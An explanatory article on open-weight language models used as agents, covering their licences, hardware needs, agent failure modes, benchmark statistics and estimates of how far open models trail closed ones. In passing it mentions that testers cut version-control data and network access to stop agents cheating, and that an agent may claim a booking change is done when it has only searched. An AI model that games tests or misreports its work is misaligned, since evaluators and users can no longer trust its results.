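# Open-weight language models as tool-using agents: capabilities, limits and the effects of open release

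## What open-weight models are and how a tool-using agent works

An open-weight language model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers adjusted during training. Together with a fairly short program, they make up the working model. A closed model stays on the servers of its developer or a licensed host, and customers can use it only by sending requests to those servers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 are closed. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has been open-weight since November 2026. By the measurements in *Open-weight models*, a running collection by the research group Epoch AI, the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months rather than years.

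Developers now build both kinds of model to work as agents. An agent is a language model run in a loop. The model chooses an action, outside software carries it out and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model stops. Agents write and test software, search the web, fill in forms and change records in databases. When the model is open-weight, its user controls the whole system and can retrain the model, and its developer cannot withdraw the release.

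### Weights, source code and service

Open source requires more than open weights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, published a definition of open-source AI in 2024. It requires the parameters, the code for training and running the system, and detailed information about the training data, all on terms that let people use the system for any purpose. Leading open-weight releases usually don't provide enough information about the data, and their terms often restrict use.

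Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, shows both shortfalls. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that Moonshot released the weights in July 2026, along with a technical report, some high-performance code for running the model and tools for operating agents at scale. The list does not include training data, so users can run K3 and train it further but cannot rebuild it. Moonshot's licence grants broad rights to use, modify and sell the model, with conditions for large businesses. A company that sells access to models and whose group revenue exceeds 20 million dollars over twelve months needs a separate agreement before any commercial use. Products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than 20 million dollars in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3". Purely internal use is exempt from both conditions. The programmer Simon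 Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, credited Moonshot for consistently calling the model "open weight" and not "open source".

Z.ai, another Chinese developer, set its threshold far higher. *GLM-5.3*, an analysis of the model of that name by the consultancy noze, found that its licence follows the MIT licence (a short, standard, permissive text) almost word for word. The only added condition is that a business that sells model access and has group revenue above 10 billion dollars a year must first pass a security review by Z.ai. noze argues that this clause is enough to keep the licence outside the formal definition of open source, because Z.ai decides what the review covers. For nearly every other company, the licence works like MIT.

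A model can be available through a service without having open weights, and the reverse is also possible. Simon Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) recorded that Moonshot began selling the model through its programming interface on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. For those two weeks or so, it was a closed model. Once the weights are out, anyone with the hardware can host the model. Willison found seven providers already offering K3 on the marketplace OpenRouter when its weights appeared, most of them at Moonshot's own price. People who rent a model depend on the host to run it correctly. The host can also switch them to a different model, which does not happen with a downloaded copy. DeepSeek, for instance, announced that from 14 September 2026 it would route every request for its top model, V4-Pro, to the smaller V4.1-Flash, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek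 launches V4.1-Flash and retires V4-Pro, its flagship model*.

The table gives one model from each of the main families as of December 2026.

| Model | Developer | Weights released | Total parameters | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) | 5 November 2026 | 2.8 trillion | Moonshot's own |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai (China) | late August 2026 | 753 billion | Z.ai's own, close to MIT |
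| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | DeepSeek (China) | September 2026 | 552 billion | MIT |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507 | Alibaba (China) | July 2025 | 235 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| Ergo | Amazon (US) | 1 December 2026 | 1.1 trillion | Amazon's own |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral (France) | late October 2026 | about 1 trillion | — |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI (US) | August 2025 | 117 billion | Apache 2.0 |

The release date and size of K3.1 Pro come from TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). noze dates the release of the GLM-5.3 weights to 25 August, while KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026) dates it to 28 August. According to KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026), Amazon's licence for Ergo is more generous than its name suggests but is still not an open-source licence. The Next Web reported the Mistral release in October 2026. The sizes of the Qwen and gpt-oss models come from *Beyond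 Query Memorization* (2026), a paper on choosing between models. These models are more than a year old, and at least Qwen has a newer one, Qwen3.8-Max, which Z.ai compared with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Apache 2.0, like MIT, is a standard permissive licence.

### Why a downloadable model seldom runs on a laptop

Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only about 104 billion of them for any one token, a token being a word or a piece of a word. It can do this because it is a mixture-of-experts model. In a "dense" network every parameter takes part in processing every token. In a mixture of experts, most layers hold many parallel sub-networks, the experts, and a small component called the router. For each token the router scores all the experts in the layer and selects the few with the highest scores. The layer then adds up the outputs of those few, each with a weight from the router:

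y = Σ gᵢ(x) · Eᵢ(x), summed over the selected experts only,

where x is the layer's input for that token, Eᵢ is expert number i and gᵢ is the router's weight for it. The name suggests specialists in law or chemistry, but nobody assigns the experts a subject, and the division of labour emerges during training.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of K3. K3 has 93 layers, only one of them dense, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that K3 activates 16 of its 896 experts. The other large models also activate only some of their experts. Ergo activates 8 of 256, plus one that every token passes through, according to TrustList's directory entry *Ergo*. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash activates 6 of 384, plus one such expert, according to vLLM's deployment instructions, *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*.

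This design reduces computation but not memory use. K3.1 Pro uses roughly as much computation per token as a dense model with 104 billion parameters, under 4% of its own 2.8 trillion. But all of its parameters have to be quickly accessible, because the next token may go to quite different experts.

Quantisation reduces the memory a model needs. Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes, so K3.1 Pro's 2.8 trillion parameters take about 5.6 terabytes. Quantisation replaces each parameter with the nearest value from a much smaller set; four bits allow only sixteen values. To keep the rounding errors small, a block of neighbouring parameters shares a scale factor, and the software multiplies the parameters by that factor when it uses them. At four bits per parameter, K3.1 Pro still needs about 1.4 terabytes, according to a calculation in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶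 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), a report for the Chinese technology site ITHome. 问舟 concludes that a single machine with consumer graphics cards has almost no chance of running it.

Real files are somewhat larger than this arithmetic suggests, because they also contain scale factors and developers keep some parts at higher precision. DeepSeek V4.1-Flash stores the experts at 4 bits, nearly everything else at 8, and the tables that convert tokens to numbers and back at 16. Amazon publishes Ergo at 16 bits (2.22 terabytes), 8 bits (1.17 terabytes) and 4 bits (626 gigabytes). At half a byte for each of its 1.1 trillion parameters, the 4-bit version would be 550 gigabytes. Willison gave the K3 download as 1.56 terabytes.

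A laptop has perhaps 16 to 64 gigabytes of memory. In principle, its owner could leave the weights on disk and load experts as the router selects them. But at 4 bits per parameter, the 104 billion parameters active for each token take up 52 gigabytes, and a fast laptop drive reads about 7 gigabytes a second. Loading them would take about seven seconds per token in the worst case. At that rate, an agent that writes 10,000 tokens during a task would need most of a day.

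Coarser quantisation and smaller models reduce the hardware requirement. KIberblick puts the minimum for GLM-5.3 at 217 gigabytes, or about 2.3 bits per parameter. Rounding this coarse tends to reduce accuracy, so a score for the full model may not hold for the compressed copy that a hobbyist or a small laboratory runs. Many users choose a smaller model instead. By noze's count, GLM-5.3-Flash, which has 321 billion parameters, had 441,348 downloads by 2 September, compared with 94,403 for the full GLM-5.3. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier, meaning the best publicly available performance, within a year or less.

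### One agent task, step by step

Suppose a passenger asks an airline's agent to move a flight from Lisbon to Berlin from Friday to Saturday, arriving before 18:00 and for at most 80 euros extra. A language model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, supplies its instructions and tools, runs its tool calls and manages its context, the text the model receives at each step.

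The harness first assembles that text, which contains the airline's rules (no charge without the passenger's consent, no changes to the cheapest fares), the passenger's request, and the name, purpose and arguments of each available tool. In this example the tools are `get_booking`, `search_flights`, `change_booking` and `cancel_booking`.

The model responds with a tool call, a structured request that names a function and its arguments, such as `get_booking(reference="K7QX2M")`. Nothing happens in the airline's system until the harness checks the form of the request and executes it. The harness then adds the result to the context, which shows a changeable fare for one passenger on Friday 11 December. Using this result, the model calls `search_flights(origin="LIS", destination="BER", date="2026-12-12")`. The search returns three flights, one arriving at 11:00 for 140 euros more, one at 16:40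 for 65 euros more and one at 20:15 for 20 euros more. Only the 16:40 arrival meets both of the passenger's conditions. The model outputs a request for the passenger to approve the extra 65 euros. Once the passenger agrees, the model calls `change_booking`, receives a confirmation number and ends with a short message.

A sound test of this agent checks the airline's database rather than relying on the agent's closing message. The test confirms that the passenger has a seat on the right Saturday flight, that the Friday seat is free again, and that there is a single charge of 65 euros.

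The model can fail at any step. It may pick the wrong tool, for example cancelling the booking in order to make a new one and so forfeiting the fare. It may pick the right tool but pass a wrong argument, such as Sunday's date. In a long conversation it may lose track of the 80-euro limit, because the limit appeared much earlier in the context or the harness cut that part to save space, and then favour the cheap flight at 20:15. It may stop early and tell the passenger that the change is complete when it has only searched. When a call returns an error, perhaps because the last seat has just been sold, it may repeat the same call until it runs out of turns. The database check catches all five failures but does not show which one occurred, so researchers who want to know why an agent failed must read its record of calls.

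An agent's test results therefore depend partly on its harness. When Z.ai tested GLM-5.3, it used a competitor's harness, Anthropic's Claude Code, with the model's reasoning effort at maximum and no web tools. On one benchmark, it also removed all version-control information and restricted network access to keep the agent from cheating, according to noze, which cites the footnotes of the model's documentation. The same model could score differently under other settings.

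Those footnotes also describe an unusual token budget, the limit on how much text a model may read and write during one task. ExploitGym tests whether agents can turn software flaws into working attacks, and Z.ai labelled its results "2h" and "6h". Z.ai adjusted these hours, which are not clock time, for the speed at which each model generates text, 115 tokens a second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3. In two real hours of continuous generation, GLM-5.3 would produce 828,000 tokens and K3 only 288,000, so results under a real time limit would partly reflect server speed. GLM-5.3 also scored higher with the larger budget, solving 105 of the 869 tasks under the two-hour label and 130 under the six-hour one.

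### Why long tasks magnify small differences

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, if the steps are independent and if nothing repairs an error, then it completes a task of n steps with probability pⁿ. For twenty steps:

- at p = 0.99, 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82
- at p = 0.95, 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

These two agents differ by only four percentage points on a test of single steps, but on the twenty-step task the 99% agent succeeds more than twice as often. The same formula gives the task length at which an agent's chance of success falls to one half, which is ln 0.5 / ln p, where p is the success rate per step. That length is about 69 steps for the 99% agent and between 13 and 14 for the 95% agent, so an error rate five times as high shortens the feasible task to about a fifth.

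The formula is a crude guide to real agents because both of its assumptions fail. Steps are not independent. An agent that misreads the fare rules at the start will probably get several later steps wrong, while one that has understood the task may get them all right. In the extreme case, an agent performs every step correctly on 95% of tasks and every step wrongly on the other 5%. Its success rate is then 0.95 both per step and per task, far above the 0.36 that the formula gives.

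Agents can also repair their errors. If an agent notices and fixes a share r of its mistakes before they do harm, its effective error rate per step is (1 − p)(1 − r). With p = 0.95 and r = 0.8, that is 0.01, so an agent with a raw accuracy of 95% that repairs four in five mistakes does as well over twenty steps as one with 99% accuracy that repairs none. Moonshot's announcement of K3.1 Pro describes repair over a much longer stretch. In an internal test, the model built a simulator of human walking and improved its controller over 167 rounds of work and 420 reviews. The simulated figure had at first collapsed within seconds, but by the end it walked for 11.2 seconds. When adjusting the training reward failed to improve the arm movements, the model began testing how the simulator behaved instead. Developers choose such examples to impress, and this one doesn't show how often the model succeeds.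 It does show why multiplying step accuracies can badly understate what an agent achieves when it has feedback and a large token budget. However, repair uses tokens, and some actions, such as cancelling a non-refundable ticket, cannot be undone.

### One success in three attempts, or three in three

Agents behave differently from one attempt to the next, because a model normally picks each token with some randomness and tools may return different results. Researchers therefore report two quantities. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

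pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and pass^k = pᵏ.

With p = 0.6 and k = 3, pass@3 is 1 − 0.4³ ≈ 0.94 and pass^3 is 0.6³ ≈ 0.22. Which number matters depends on the use. A programmer with reliable automatic tests can run an agent three times and keep whichever version passes, so the relevant figure is 0.94. The same is true for an attacker who needs only one working exploit. An airline cannot rebook a passenger three times and keep the best outcome. It needs an agent that handles the same request correctly every time, so the relevant figure is 0.22, which is poor.

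A benchmark's average score does not determine pass^k, because tasks differ in difficulty. If an agent averages 60% on two benchmarks, its pass^3 can still differ between them. On one, it might have a 60% chance of solving each task on any run, which gives a pass^3 of 0.22. On the other, it might always solve 60% of the tasks and never solve the rest, so that pass@3 and pass^3 are both 0.60. Telling these cases apart requires repeated runs of every task. If a task is run n times with c successes, the standard estimate of its pass^k is C(c, k) / C(n, k), the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. The benchmark's pass^k is the average of these estimates over its tasks. Developers often publish only pass@1, the success rate. Z.ai's result on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, comes from a single run over 1,507 tasks, and Amazon (2026) gave its own coding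 results as pass@1 when it announced Ergo. Such figures are enough to rank models by average success, but they do not show how often an agent that succeeded once would succeed again.

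## Composite indices: how many months open models trail

A success rate describes one model on one benchmark. Once the best models solve nearly every task, the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them and developers stop reporting it. To compare models over a year or more, researchers combine many benchmarks into a composite index that gives each model one score. They then convert the gap between open and closed models into time, because "31 points behind" means little to anyone who doesn't know the index. Estimates of the gap for 2026 range from about two to about ten months. Some of that disagreement is about how good open models are, but much of it comes from how the gap is calculated.

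### From a score to a number of days

To compute a lag, an analyst takes an open model's score, looks back for the first closed model that reached it and counts the days in between. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this on 3 December 2026. He used the Progress Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes as an estimate of general capability across the firm's evaluations. The closed leader that day, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open-weight model and the best American one stood as follows:

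| Open-weight model | Score | Closed model that had reached it | Lag at release | Lag on 3 December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 337 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days | 93 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 323 | Claude Fable 5 | 175 days | 177 days |

The lag at release is fixed, but the current lag grows by one day every day until somebody publishes a better open model. Moonshot's lag was 64 days at release and 93 days on 3 December, when its weights had been out for 29 days. Ergo had been out for only two days.

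The average lag over time is higher than the lag at release because the lag grows until a new open leader appears. If a new leader appears every T days and is L days behind at release, the average lag is L + T/2. With L = 64 and T = 90, the average is 109 days, so two analysts could report lags of about two months and three and a half months for the same models.

The lag also depends on which release date is used for the open model. Raschka counts to the day the weights became public, which he puts at 4 November. Moonshot had been selling access to K3.1 Pro since 23 October, and counting to that date would give 52 days. The closed frontier also moves in steps, one for each record-setting release, so the lag can take only certain values. An open model that scores one point below a closed record may appear months further behind than if it had scored one point above it.

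All these calculations measure the age of the closed models that today's open models match, not how long open models will take to reach Fable 5.2's score of 368. Nobody can know that until an open model reaches it.

### One scale for models that took different tests

Composite indices of this kind generally rest on item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, uses the simplest version. Each model i has a capability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the model solves the task with probability

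pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

A model whose capability θᵢ equals the task's difficulty δⱼ succeeds half the time. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), are e raised to the power θᵢ − δⱼ. If we divide one model's odds by another's on the same task, the difficulty cancels and the ratio depends only on the difference in capability. The formula therefore predicts the same ratio on every task.

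Software then finds the values of θ and δ that best fit the table of results, even if some results are missing. If models A and B took one test and models B and C took another, B's results link the two tests, so A and C get comparable scores even though they were never tested on the same question. Only the differences between scores are meaningful, so the scale is arbitrary. CAISI (2026) uses a scale on which a 200-point increase triples the odds of solving a task.

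Its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the open-weight model that DeepSeek released in April 2026, gave V4 a score of 800 and OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 a score of 1260. The difference is 460 points, so GPT-5.5's odds are 3^(460/200) = 3^2.3 ≈ 12.5 times as high. On a task that V4 solves half the time, V4's odds are 1, GPT-5.5's are 12.5, and 12.5 / 13.5 gives a success rate of about 93%. The same ratio turns 10% into 58% and 90% into 99%. (The factor of three is rounded. A later CAISI report defines the scale as 400 points for a tenfold increase, as in chess ratings, which makes the ratio about 14 and leaves the 93% where it was.)

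The difference looks smaller on a whole benchmark because a benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. If V4 solved half of the tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, it would average 50%, and GPT-5.5 would average about 79%.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro, eight months behind or two

CAISI ran V4 on servers it rented, with the settings DeepSeek recommends. It chose nine benchmarks in five domains, and for the agent tasks it gave every model the same simple harness and token budget. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for comparison.

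| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| Software | PortBench | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100 | 92 | 97 |
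| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 96 |
| All | Fitted score | 1260 | 999 | 800 |

The headline lag of 8 months comes from V4's fitted score, which was about level with that of GPT-5, released by OpenAI about that much earlier. By CAISI's reading, the benchmark results in DeepSeek's own technical report placed V4 beside Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. DeepSeek estimated that it trailed the frontier by roughly 3 to 6 months, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its ‘Sputnik moment’*.

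V4 is within seven percentage points of GPT-5.5 on six of the nine tests and beats Opus 4.6 on four. Its overall score is low because it trails GPT-5.5 by 33 to 39 points on the other three tests, ARC-AGI-2, CTF-Archive and PortBench. These three make up half the total because the five domains count equally, as do the benchmarks within each domain. Among these nine tests, ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive each carry a fifth of the weight and PortBench a tenth.

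The results also fit poorly with the formula's assumption that each model has a single ability. GPT-5.5 and V4 tie on PUMaC, a high-school mathematics contest, which could not happen if GPT-5.5's odds were 12.5 times V4's on every task. Both score near the ceiling there, however, which hides some of the difference. The 460-point gap is an average over domains with very different gaps. It is of little use for choosing a model for mathematics problems, and a wide gap is likely when rewriting software in another programming language, which PortBench tests.

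### Objections to CAISI's method

Florian Brand and Nathan Lambert (2026) picked out the same three tests in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, an issue of their newsletter on open models. They noted that CAISI ran only part of CTF-Archive on V4 and estimated the rest from the fitted model, that it scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard, and that PortBench is private. Nobody outside CAISI can check PortBench for faulty tasks or rerun it. When CAISI released the V4 results, it had promised a detailed description of PortBench but had not published one.

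CAISI reports that it fixed its list of benchmarks before seeing results, so it could not have picked the tests on which V4 did badly, though the list could still be unrepresentative. To rule out a faulty installation, it also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. This is good evidence that the model ran correctly on single questions, but GPQA-Diamond involves no tools, so it can't show whether the agent tests brought out V4's full ability.

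The more serious objection concerns the harness. Brand and Lambert argue that CAISI and Epoch AI both test coding with a bare loop, a command line and a fixed number of tokens, whereas developers train their models to work in fuller harnesses such as Claude Code. As an example of what such tests miss, they cite the porting of Bun, a widely used programming tool, from one language to another. The port involved a million lines of changes and came at a time when porting benchmarks suggested models couldn't do such work. Brand and Lambert would test each model with the harness and prompts that suit it best. This would measure each model at its best, but the scores would also reflect the quality of the harness. Brand thinks the best open models are closer to the closed ones than the indices suggest, while Lambert thinks they are further away.

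CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) uses a fixed token budget in which each token the model writes counts in full, each distinct input token counts 23%, and every input token, repeats included, counts a further 2%. Suppose an agent writes 200,000 tokens and reads 400,000 distinct ones. Because each call sends the context again, it may process 20 million input tokens. Its count is 200,000 + 92,000 + 400,000 = 692,000, more than half of it from rereading. CAISI allowed one million for PortBench and CTF-Archive and 500,000 for SWE-Bench Verified, a test built from real bug reports. This agent would finish within the first limit but run out of tokens under the second. A model that takes many short steps, or reasons at length before each one, can therefore score lower than it would with a larger budget.

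Prompts also affect scores. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on mathematics using a prompt supplied by Z.ai, and scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. The leading models differ by less than that on these tests.

In the same assessment, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, came out level with GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of about 6 months. That is two months shorter than V4's lag, but some of the apparent gain probably comes from a change in the set of tests. ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 had one of its worst results, was dropped, and a test of writing software exploits was added. GLM-5.2 and V4 scored within about two percentage points of each other on seven of the eight tests that both took. GLM-5.2 had a clear lead only on CTF-Archive, 39% to 32%.

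### What V4 costs to use

CAISI also compared costs, and found V4 cheaper than OpenAI's small closed model GPT-5.4 mini on 5 of 7 benchmarks. The results ranged from 53% less expensive to 41% more expensive. The two models have similar overall scores, 800 and 749, and their prices explain part of the spread:

| Price per million tokens | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
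| Input reread from a cache | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

V4 costs more than twice as much for new text but only about a fifth as much for text it has already processed, so it suits agents that resend the same context at every step. The cost of a task also depends on how many tokens each model uses.

This comparison is narrow. It includes only one US model, GPT-5.4 mini, because CAISI excluded those that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. It also omits two of the nine benchmarks for technical reasons. The averages cover only tasks that both models solved, so they leave out the money spent on failures. This may matter little here, since the two models have similar success rates on most of the tests. The comparison can't show whether V4 is better value than GPT-5.5, which costs more but solves many tasks that V4 can't.

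### Epoch AI's index and the treatment of ties

The Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's general index, is calculated from scores on whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the statistical method, which places models and benchmarks on one scale without assuming how capability grows over time. A model's expected score on a benchmark is σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, and D and α are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. On a steep benchmark, a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most tasks to solving most of them. For readability, Epoch AI scaled the index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to receive a score.

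In October 2025, Epoch AI reported that open-weight models had trailed by an average of 3 months since January 2023. The unrounded estimate was 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval from 1.1 to 5.3. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average gap for the year to date at 4 months, or 8 points on the index.

Scores on the index are uncertain by several points, so the measured lag depends on what counts as catching up. For the 2026 figure, Epoch refitted the index many times on randomly resampled benchmark results. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model available and found the most recent closed leader that this model beat in at least 5% of the refits. It then counted the days since that leader was at the frontier. This rule is lenient because it can credit an open model with catching up when the model is probably still behind. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored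 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored 153.5. K2.6 had not caught up by score alone, but its interval ran from 148 to 159, so it may well have caught up under the 5% rule. When Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from 4 months to 6.

The choice of tie rule alone changes the estimated lag by two months, twice the difference between Epoch AI's two headline figures. The 8-point gap in scores is more reliable because it doesn't depend on a tie rule. Epoch AI compares it to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

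### Public and private tests

An analysis from about May 2026 measured the lag on each of 17 benchmarks instead of using a composite score. It set thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open model crossing it. For instance, OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024 that DeepSeek-R1 passed in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. The results were based on about 110 such intervals. Open models trailed by roughly 4 to 6 months on the nine benchmarks with public questions, and by 8 to 10 months on the eight with private questions.

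Contamination or tuning could produce this difference. In contamination, test questions end up in the training data and a model partly memorizes the answers. In tuning, a developer trains on tasks built to resemble a well-known benchmark, or keeps whichever version of a model scores best on it, without training on the actual questions. Both raise scores on public benchmarks more than on private ones. They would explain the difference only if they helped open-weight developers more than closed ones, which Epoch AI considers plausible. It warns that its own estimate of the lag may therefore be too low.

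The figure for private tests has its own problems, several of which make the gap look too large. Testers who want to keep questions secret often run open models through outside hosts that promise not to store data, and a model can perform worse on some hosts than when its developer runs it. A few of the private benchmarks are also not fully private. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, a collection of hard mathematics problems, and testers have to send ARC-AGI questions to closed models' servers to test them. If closed models benefited from this exposure, they crossed the thresholds earlier than they otherwise would have. Many benchmarks lacked results for some important models, so the analysts had to judge which intervals to keep, and they left most of those judgements to a language model.

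CAISI's results for V4 only partly fit the pattern. Two of the three tests on which V4 did badly, PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set, are held-out benchmarks, meaning their questions are not public. The third, CTF-Archive, is public, and V4 was as far behind on it as on the other two, so familiarity with the questions can't be the whole explanation. The three tests are also harder for today's models than the mathematics contests, where every model in the table scores above 90% and a large difference in ability may barely show.

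### Whether the gap is closing

The analysts also disagree about whether the gap is growing. The comparison of 17 benchmarks found that it was smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and had grown since. Brand and Lambert also read CAISI's chart as showing a widening gap, but on Epoch's index they see it staying between roughly 3 and 7 months since R1. Epoch's estimate rose from 3 months to 4, but this is weak evidence of growth because the two figures are averaged differently. The 3-month figure is an average across capability levels and almost three years, while the 4-month figure averages the daily gap over five months.

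Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and argue that the time open models take to catch up with closed ones halves with each era. They use a separate set of benchmarks for each era, set the best result on each benchmark to 100, scale the other results relative to it and average them. Open models needed 8.5 months to match the first closed model of the reasoning era. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

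Three eras are weak evidence for such a rule, and the result depends on which closed model is chosen to start the era. GPT-5.2 came out within weeks of Opus 4.5 and scored higher on their tests. GLM-5.2 took 6 months to pass it, which is more than half of 8.5 months. The 6-month figure agrees with CAISI's finding for the same two models, and because the two groups used almost entirely different tests, it is one of the better-supported figures for mid-2026.

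Individual releases have changed estimates of the gap considerably. When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, the newsletter Interconnects judged that a debated gap of 6 to 9 months had shrunk to perhaps 3 to 5. Raschka later calculated that K3 trailed by 95 days at release. His figures for other models show no clear trend: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 64 for K3.1 Pro and 175 for Ergo.

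Some of these comparisons are between countries, such as CAISI's chart of American and Chinese models. The gap between countries differs from the gap between open and closed models, though readers often equate the two because the leading Chinese models are mostly open and the leading American ones closed. In 2024, for example, the strongest open model was American. Epoch AI rated that model, Llama 3.1 405B, level with the best closed model of the time. Partly for this reason, Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, about twice its estimate of the lag for open models over nearly the same period. By December 2026, the best American open-weight model was about three months behind the best Chinese one.

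One model's lag also does not represent the lag of all open models. CAISI called V4 the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, but *Recent open weights model launches* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) lists V4 at 52 on the company's Intelligence Index, behind Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro at 54 and GPT-5.5 at 60. V4's 8-month lag may therefore overstate how far the best open model trailed that month. The lag also varies by skill. In mid-2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated it at 4 to 7 months in cybersecurity.

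### Closed models that nobody outside can use

Every estimate so far measures the lag from the date a closed model becomes available, but developers finish training earlier, sometimes much earlier. Cloutier and colleagues put the delay between the end of training and release at 218 days for GPT-4. For Anthropic's Mythos, they assume that training ended in mid-February 2026, 114 days before the release of Claude Fable 5. Ergo matched Fable 5's score 175 days after that release, so its lag would be 289 days, or nine and a half months, if measured from the assumed end of training. A fair comparison would also subtract the time Amazon took between finishing Ergo and publishing it.

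Epoch AI and Raschka both warn that their figures may understate how far open models trail, because some closed models never reach the public and an index can't include a model without published results. A company choosing between models it can use today can ignore this, but it matters for predicting when an ability first seen inside a laboratory will appear in a model anyone can download, because the time the laboratory held its model back adds to the published lag.

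## Benchmarks of multi-step tool use

Tests of particular skills show roughly which kinds of work account for open-weight models' lag of several months behind closed ones. On tasks that need one or two tool calls, open-weight models small enough for a desktop computer come close to the best closed model of mid-2025. The best open model of late 2026 is about level with the closed leaders in terminal work and office tasks, but far behind in scientific computing. Smaller open models fail when they have to respect several constraints throughout a long task, or when they do work that few benchmarks cover.

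### From a single call to a ten-step plan

The simplest test of tool use gives the model a request and a list of functions, and software compares the model's call with the correct one. This test doesn't show whether an agent can use the result of one call in the next. *AgentFloor* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) therefore uses 30 tasks in six tiers of five, with each tier adding one demand. It reports 16,542 scored runs, covering 16 open-weight models with 0.27 to 32 billion parameters and OpenAI's closed GPT-5. The table compares GPT-5 with Google's Gemma 4 26B, the open model with the best overall result.

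| Tier | What the agent must do | Steps allowed | Gemma 4 26B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A0 | Follow instructions without tools | 1 | 100% | 80% |
| A | Make one tool call | 2 | 100% | 98% |
| B | Make two calls, the second using the first's result | 4 | 73% | 82% |
| C | Choose the next step from an intermediate result | 6 | 53% | 51% |
| D | Combine several sources and handle conflicts | 8 | 40% | 42% |
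| E | Plan a long task under lasting constraints | 10 | 0% | 10% |
| All | | | 60.0% | 59.6% |

Every model had the same eight tools, for jobs such as looking up a record, checking a constraint and submitting a decision. The tools worked on a small fixed database, so changes in outside services couldn't affect the results. To pass, a model had to give the right answer and make the required calls in the right order. It also had to avoid certain errors, such as calling a tool that doesn't exist or repeating an identical call. Software made nearly all of these checks, and a language model judged the few that depended on meaning.

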